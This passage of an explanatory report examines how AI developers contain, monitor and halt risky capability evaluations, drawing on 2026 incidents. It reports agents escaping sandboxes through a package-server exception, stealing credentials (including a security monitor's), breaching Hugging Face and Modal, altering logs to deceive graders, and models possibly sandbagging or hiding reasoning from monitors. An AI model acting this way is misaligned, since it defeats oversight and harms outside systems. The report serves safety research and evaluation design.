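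OpenAI's package server was a fault of this kind. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then went through the package server, which had its own access to the internet. The sandbox and the network controls were separate technologies, but both had an exception for the package server.

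A single mistaken belief can also weaken several precautions at once. At Irregular, the people running the tests believed that the environment was sealed. The model's prompt included this claim, and the belief probably also made live monitoring seem unnecessary. Checking the connection before each series of tests is valuable because it can correct the belief that the other precautions depend on.

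The ability of the model can also link layers that have no technical fault in common. Suppose that 1 model in 20 is very good at finding flaws and gets through any given layer with a chance of 1 in 5, while the others never get through. Averaged over all models, each layer still fails 1 time in 100. But the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004

or 1 in 2,500, which is 400 times the figure for independent layers. Evaluators who estimate the strength of their layers from tests on ordinary models will be far too optimistic about an exceptional one, and finding exceptional models is the purpose of the test.

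OpenAI wants several independent controls to prevent an attack, detect it and limit the damage. The controls also have to be out of the model's reach. On 19 July, agents reading secrets in OpenAI's systems obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no sabotage of the monitoring, but an agent with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the system meant to detect it.

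### Monitoring and shutdown

In the example, the evaluator starts the 1,000 runs. Anthropic requires its partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, using either fixed rules or another AI model given the scope. If a run goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and the run ends.

Anthropic has built an internal classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. It blocks these actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts someone.

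OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in every evaluation where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys that a legitimate run would not need to touch. Staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. They no longer have to prove that an alert is real before pausing. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the run after the security alert of 27 June, because the scanning was real.

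A person responding to an alert may still be too slow. Early on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a specially made file to Hugging Face, and three minutes later it had credentials from one of Hugging Face's servers. The agent had been preparing the file since 03:12, almost an hour and a half earlier. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of noticing a problem and gives them another 30 minutes to assess it. An alert during the preparation would have come just in time, but one triggered by the upload would have come far too late. Automatic blocking avoids this delay, and OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

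If hundreds of agents share the same problem, evaluators need a way to stop them all. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt all evaluations of a certain type, or all those using a certain agent or task. The need for such tools was clear in July, when responders began stopping ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July but did not fully block new ones until the next day. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, but on 29 July it had to shut down one more version it had overlooked.

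The table compares the main published measures.

| Stage | Anthropic's requirements for partners | OpenAI's plan | AISI's changes and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Off by default, with exceptions agreed for particular tests | No direct or indirect access for high-risk work, except through a service that supplies cached web content | Staff must justify access for each test |
| Isolation | Hardened sandbox, with keys kept outside | Virtual machines and two separate network layers | Strength chosen to match the risk, up to virtual machines |
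| Checks | The tested model probes the sandbox; every task has a solution | Regular automated attacks on its own research systems | Tasks are solvable by the intended route |
| Monitoring | Reasoning, actions and traffic | Reasoning, machines and networks | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Stopping | A breach of scope ends the run | Pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is false | Out-of-scope actions blocked as they happen |

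Anthropic's list covers the design of the test in more detail, while OpenAI's has more on the computers that run it. An evaluator needs both, because an impossible task can lead an agent to attack even a good sandbox, and a well-designed task doesn't protect against a flaw in a shared server. OpenAI puts more emphasis on training its models to recognise a broken task and stop safely. This is useful, but it can fail in the same run as the rest of the model's good behaviour.

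Anthropic also depends on other organisations to follow its rules. It has resumed outside hacking tests with the practices in place, but no independent audit of its partners has appeared. When OpenAI published its plan, several parts were still under development, including the shutdown tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier called AISI's lessons "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He was endorsing the intentions, and none of the three organisations has yet published evidence of how well its new measures work over many tests.

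### Would the new monitoring have caught the July attack?

The closest thing to such evidence is OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Some tried to erase or alter their records to deceive the automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors read.

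But OpenAI made this judgement about its own system after the event. It acknowledges that it used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting the behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor adjusted in this way should do well on that incident, but this is little evidence that it would catch a different kind of attack. OpenAI also gave no rate of false alarms, which matters because a monitor that flagged every hacking run would have caught the attack too.

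The claim is also vague about timing. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, took over a Modal customer's application on the morning of 9 July, and took the first credentials from Hugging Face's server early on 11 July. A warning "more than a day" before that last step could have come before the agents reached the internet or after they had taken over the application on Modal.

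An outside group could test the claim better by running the monitor on old records that OpenAI had not used to improve it, some with unauthorised behaviour and some without. The result would show how many cases of unauthorised behaviour the monitor catches and how many harmless runs it stops.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 runs in the example go out of scope. The monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the other 990, or about 2 per cent. Although the monitor is quite accurate by most standards, only 9 of its 29 alarms are real.

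People who keep seeing false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models kept training in them. The reviewers were under pressure because the company was producing new environments faster than its systems could check them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

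False alarms also distort the score if they end runs automatically. Runs in which the model attacks aggressively are the most likely to trigger a monitor, and they may also be the most successful. If the model would have retrieved the flag legitimately in 40 of the 1,000 runs, and all 20 wrongly stopped runs are among them, the measured success rate falls from 4 per cent to 2, and the monitor has lowered *s*, the chance that the test shows an ability the model has.

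The evaluator can limit this error by pausing a run instead of ending it, and resuming it if a person finds that the alarm was false. If runs can't be resumed, the evaluator should report the stopped ones separately. In the example, the results would list 20 successes and 29 stopped runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to about 5 per cent. Counting every stopped run as a failure would hide this uncertainty from whoever decides whether to release the model.

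### Can containment keep up with the models?

Marchand and colleagues' benchmark shows how quickly models have learned to get out of containers. When the team first tested models in late 2025 and early 2026, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts on tasks of medium difficulty, and no model solved any task at the two hardest levels. Within two months of publication, the team had tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure its ability. Part of the improvement probably came from a higher token limit, because the newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt and the earlier ones had 2.5 million.

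Every task in the benchmark uses a known type of weakness, which a careful evaluator can remove before a test. Marchand and colleagues therefore show only that an outdated or badly configured container no longer holds a strong model, not that containment in general has failed. But keeping everything up to date is hard even for a large company. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a published attack on a recently disclosed Linux flaw to get from a container to the machine running it.

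Unknown flaws are harder to deal with because nobody can repair them until they are found. A developer can let the new model search its own sandbox for flaws before anyone else has the model, and each repair then protects all later tests. Older models are not an adequate substitute, since the dangerous flaws are those that only the new model can find. This method assumes that the model reports what it finds. If it found a way out and did not report it, the evaluator would have false confidence in the sandbox, which is a good reason for close supervision and the second sandbox.

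Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal evaluations with automated monitors and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but no outside system was compromised as a result. The search covered only Anthropic's own set-up, and Anthropic's first search for accidents at Irregular had missed one.

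The most dependable barrier is to have no route to the internet, even through another service, because the model then has no connection whose flaws it could exploit. The testing software still has to send commands into the sandbox and read the results, and AISI is considering how to protect Inspect against agents that try to attack it through that channel. For the most capable models, an evaluator should probably assume that any one layer might fail because of an unknown flaw, and make sure that the machine behind it holds nothing valuable and gives no access to other systems.

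### Whether monitoring changes the behaviour

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it knows it is contained or monitored. To study what an agent can learn from inside a sandbox, AISI asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out how and why it had been deployed. According to *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed some of the institute's research history. AISI strengthened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means.

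OpenClaw also concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers had asked it to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would discover this while working on another task. Some measures that make a sandbox safer also make it less convincing. Removing every identifying detail, for example, may not hide the test, because AISI points out that a suspiciously empty environment can itself suggest one.

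A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being monitored will mislead an evaluator who wants to know what it is inclined to do. This is less of a problem in a capability test, where the model may still do its best. In that case, the monitor affects the result only if it interferes with the work. The exception is a model that deliberately performs badly to appear harmless.

Monitoring during training carries a further risk. If a monitor lowers the reward for visible misconduct, it may teach the model to hide it. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. It had also discovered that some earlier training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to conceal what it is considering. It has since added technical measures to prevent this.

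Monitoring a model's reasoning will be useful only as long as the model writes down its intentions. Evaluators can check whether it still does by comparing the written reasoning with records of its actions and network traffic. If they find fewer suspicious thoughts in a new model than in an earlier one, but just as many suspicious actions, the new model is probably better at hiding its reasoning.

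### Harmless stand-ins in biology

In a biology test, the main danger is that somebody makes or learns to make something harmful, and a sandbox does little to prevent that. Question-and-answer tests avoid the laboratory, but they can't show whether a model's advice helps a person who has to carry it out. To measure this, evaluators can use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They included growing cells but did not require anyone to make a dangerous pathogen. One group could use AI models and the other relied on the internet.

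In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks, with the largest difference in growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped people considerably or hindered them slightly.

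The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. An easier sequence or more time would have produced more successes, but the trial might then have resembled the dangerous work less closely.

Stand-ins work mainly by reducing the harm an accident would do, which is *A* in the simple comparison. A participant's mistake spoils an experiment but endangers nobody outside the laboratory. However, the trial could not measure whether AI helps someone obtain restricted materials, choose a dangerous design, produce a large quantity or spread it. It also did not test people with more training, who might get more from the same advice. Its models dated from the middle of 2025.

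As with other tests that are easier than the harm they stand for, the evaluator learns more from failure than from success. If people succeed at the stand-in task with a model's help, the evaluator has to judge how much harder the missing steps are, and the experts best able to judge that may be unable to publish their reasons. Participants also keep any skills they learn, so even a harmless task requires some care in choosing them.

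## Deciding whether a test may run and when it must stop

Containment and monitoring reduce the risk of a test but don't eliminate it, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Nobody can yet measure most of the quantities needed to compare the harm of an accident with the harm of missing a capability. But an evaluator can check six conditions before a test, and if all of them hold, the benefit is much more likely to exceed the risk.

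### Conditions to check before the first run

Biologists had to deal with useful but dangerous experiments long before AI developers did. Drawing on that experience, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that developers should decide in advance which results would count as an unacceptable risk and which protections would follow, and should disclose those protections before training and testing a model.

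| Condition | Who has proposed or adopted it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The result can change a decision | Pannu and colleagues, for biology | A dated note names the decision, who will make it and what each score would lead to |
| No safer test would answer the question | US review of gain-of-function research; AISI in part, for internet access | A reviewer drafts the safest alternative, and the evaluator explains what it would miss |
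| Containment has held against a model at least as able | Anthropic and OpenAI | Records show how long the model tried to escape and what it found |
| Exposure is smaller than in the planned use | ARC Evals, in more general terms | The evaluator compares copies, running time, safeguards and network access |
| Possible harm is bounded, and staff would notice it | OpenAI and Anthropic in part | Staff stage a harmless breach and time the alert |
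| Someone is bound to stop the test | OpenAI in part | A named person has the authority and has rehearsed the shutdown |

None of these organisations has published a rule that combines all six. The combination, the detailed comparison with planned use and most of the checks in the last column are inferences from the comparison of harms and the accidents of 2026.

A result can't change a decision that somebody has already made. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies' policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. A test in the right phase can still finish too late, so a reviewer can compare the expected date of the results with the launch date. The reviewer can also ask what the developer would do after each possible score. If the answer is always the same, the test fails the condition. OpenAI had no release to decide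 on for the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so a note for that test would have had to name another decision, such as how strictly to isolate the next model.

Reviewers of gain-of-function research ask whether a safer method would be equally effective. If reviewers of AI tests applied that standard literally, they would approve almost any dangerous test, because a safer version nearly always reveals a little less. A better question is whether the safer test would lead to the same decision. If a model crosses a threshold on an offline network, the developer already knows that the model needs stronger protections. Internet access is worth considering only if the model falls just short of the threshold.

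*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break through security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. *Securing our frontier model training environment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists three kinds of finding: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI was still finding such weaknesses after months of repairs, which is a strong reason to insist on this condition.

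These escape attempts are themselves dangerous, because they must be run before anyone knows whether the sandbox will hold. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's approach is to use saved versions of a model from partway through its training, after a safety analysis, so that the attacker grows stronger in steps.

An evaluator can also plant known weaknesses inside an outer sandbox to check whether the model reports what it finds. If the model reports only eight of ten, a report of no weaknesses does not prove that none exist. The problem is more serious if the logs show that the model used one of the other two without reporting it.

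The evaluator needs to compare exposure in the test with exposure in normal use, one item at a time. A hacking test may run fewer copies of a model than customers will, but remove safeguards that customers can't. If a model will never leave the company, the test should be compared with use by staff. The July test failed badly on that comparison, because only a few employees used the research model, while the test launched tens of thousands of agents without safeguards.

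Staging a breach is the most direct way to find out whether staff would notice a real one. Someone runs a harmless script that tries to contact a forbidden address, doesn't tell the people on call, and records when they respond. AISI's agents were active on the live internet for three days before an alert stopped them. A drill might have revealed that delay within an afternoon.

### Testing in stages

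An evaluator can limit the danger by giving the model little access at first and widening it in stages. In a hacking test, the evaluator might first ask the model how it would attack a network, then have another model simulate the network's responses. Next, a single agent would work on an isolated network, followed by many agents. The evaluator would add limited internet access only if the decision required it. Each stage would begin only if, in the previous one, the model had stayed within scope and the monitoring had worked. ARC used a simple version of this approach in 2023, when it asked GPT-4 for plans before giving it tasks.

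OpenAI applies the idea to training as well. In August 2026, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release.

A stage of limited use can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Few people were exposed to the faults, but the model reached those people because the existing tests did not cover these failures.

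Staged testing depends on warning signs appearing before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the two might appear together, and argue that nobody can predict the size of the gap between them. A model that does badly on the planning questions might still succeed once it has tools.

Frequent testing helps only if warning signs appear before the danger does. Suppose they appear one month of training earlier, and the developer tests every three months. If the timing is otherwise random, there is a two-in-three chance that no test falls within that month. Monthly tests would catch the signs if the tests were sensitive enough. But no schedule helps if the signs and the danger arrive in the same week, and the jump between OpenAI's models on AISI's Zero Energy network shows how much can change in one generation.

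A good result from one stage is also a poor guide to a much larger one. However large the first stage is, if it produces no violations, a stage with ten times as many runs could still produce about 30, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing one agent alone could not have shown what hundreds of OpenAI's agents did once they could write to one another, so adding agents should count as a new stage even if the model and the task stay the same.

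### Rules for stopping

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff are expected to pause a run unless they can show that an alert is false. The alerts start with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.

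"Expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI's technical report also describes the paged staff as having "the option" to end an experiment. In August the company was still building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert. Its September guidelines for training include an automatic pause of this kind, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Because such a pause takes effect when nobody acts, it is much harder for staff to ignore under deadline pressure.

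Restarting tests also needs a rule, because the worst decision in July was to resume them after two days of repairs. OpenAI's planned protocol would specify who may order a stop and who may approve a restart. It would also list the behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

After the accidents at Irregular, Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It resumed its own tests after adding a blocking classifier, searching recent records for escapes and moving its riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation. Outside tests resumed under the new practices for partners. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still paused pending human review or a better classifier.

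Conditions like these are better than a fixed period, which can end before the repair has worked. But Anthropic both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. When it announced that its internal tests were running again, it was still fixing the configuration errors its search had found. Resuming may have been reasonable, but an outside reviewer would have wanted to know which errors remained and in which tests.

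An earlier halt at Anthropic had a clearer standard. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repair. An evaluator could do the same with hacking tasks, suspending the faulty ones until they are repaired and continuing to run the rest.

### What a halt costs

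A halt in testing doesn't protect anyone from a model that is already in use. In the first invented example, testing averted 17.5 units of harm and added 0.5 through the risk of an accident. If the harm from an unrecognised capability builds up evenly over a year of use, each week without the test allows 17.5/52, or about 0.34, units of harm that testing would have averted. A halt of more than about ten days therefore allows more harm than the 0.5 units it could prevent.

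The answer changes if the test is very dangerous. If a capable model causes an accident 40 per cent of the time, the test adds 20 units. Repairs that reduce this to 0.5 units remove 19.5, so even halting for a year to make them would be better than running the test unrepaired.

Stopping a test is much less risky if the developer also holds back the model. In September, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests but put only part of its training on hold, so its models could keep improving while outsiders could not measure their hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* noted that both companies had slowed some work but neither was stopping.

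A developer that pauses alone also loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI later said that its pause had hurt it competitively and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That uncertainty gives every company an incentive to keep pauses short, and common rules could weaken that incentive.

### Who reviews the decision

ARC Evals' outside committee had no legal power over the organisation, but it could advise on the work with the greatest potential for catastrophe and criticise the organisation publicly. Public criticism is a real sanction for a small organisation that depends on its reputation, but it can prevent an accident only if the committee hears about a test beforehand.

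Companies rely mostly on internal reviewers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Outside evaluators can refuse to run a test, but they depend on the developer for access and can't stop tests the developer runs itself.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for companies to log serious misbehaviour by their agents and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several companies in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's own investigators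 did not get all of this access at OpenAI, where they could not question the research model behind most of the attack.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation can take weeks or months, which is too slow for deciding whether to stop a test already under way. Testers can still use one to determine whether the cause of the problem is gone before they restart the test. OpenAI had not determined this when it resumed testing in July.

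Review before a test could take the form of a **safety case**. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operational context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a long-term goal.

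Under the proposal, several senior leaders would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The people responsible for the training would also be judged on the safety case in their performance reviews. Developers would attack their own containment to test it and store agents' records where nobody could alter them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that this would be enough but thought that full implementation would be a very large improvement. However, only company employees would have a veto, and the guidelines cover training rather than every capability test.

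Making a safety case for a test can be circular, because a developer may need the test to find out whether the model is safe. Developers can avoid this by arguing for the safety of the test and of the release separately. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument for deployment in a given context, and an offline sandbox is a very different context from a public product. The safety case for a test can assume that the model has the dangerous capability and rely entirely on containment, monitoring and the ability to stop the test.

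### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, including extra computing time, better tools and fine-tuning, with effort that matches what realistic misusers could manage. Its security commitments mainly concern theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself.

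Under the code, companies should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This deadline would not have shortened the nine days between the first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. A duty to report the earlier takeover of the package server might have led to outside advice before the restart.

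California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including some from internal use. It sets no standard for elicitation. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

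California's narrow definition of a critical incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain events that cause death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially raises a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in probably met none of these descriptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, covers released models but covers internal ones only in some cases. Legal duties are therefore least certain for an unreleased model under test, although it may be the most dangerous model a company has.

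In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Neither step alone would give anyone outside a company the power to stop a test.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

The conditions in the US health department's 2017 framework for funding research on enhanced pandemic pathogens could be applied to AI tests with few changes. Reviewers had to find that the work was scientifically sound and ethically justifiable, that the benefits justified the risks, and that the laboratory could do it safely and respond quickly to an accident. They also had to find that no feasible, equally effective method posed less risk. The government issued a broader policy in May 2024. A year later,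 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and required that the 2024 policy be replaced.

Pannu and colleagues also conclude from this history that lists of dangerous pathogens are easy to follow but miss new threats. The 2024 policy therefore gave its highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen they began with. A review of AI tests should likewise depend on what the model could do under the test conditions. Under a list of named tests, ExploitGym would have counted as routine because OpenAI had run it before.

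Enhancing a virus creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, but if evaluators decide not to test a model, the company still has it and may still sell it. The two cases are more alike when evaluators fine-tune a model to be more dangerous, or when a company builds a research model it never means to release.

The means of control also differ. The US government can withhold grants from a university, but AI companies pay for their own tests. Biologists have agreed on standard levels of laboratory containment, while AI evaluators have only recently begun to publish theirs. A committee that spends months on one experiment could not examine every test of a new model before the model's release. It could instead approve a type of test, with limits on access and the number of agents, and review that approval when a more capable model arrived.

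### Testing less or carrying on

Tests are becoming harder to control, and some are becoming less informative. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that today's systems are so capable that it is difficult to keep testing them in a controlled way. OpenAI has already placed Astra above the company's highest threshold for hacking, so another high score would not change its category, but the test would risk another break-in. A developer in this position could skip the test, apply the strictest protections and spend the effort saved on making them work.

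That argument is persuasive for tests whose only purpose is to confirm a known danger, but much less so for tests that help a developer choose protections. A company that stops measuring while it goes on training will not know when its safeguards become too weak. Even Barnett and Thiergart think tests should probably go ahead when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind them, though they object to using the results as proof of safety.

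A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to test even offline, with constant monitoring and someone ready to stop it. It would then be hard to justify training that model further or giving it to employees, who need it connected to real systems to do their work.
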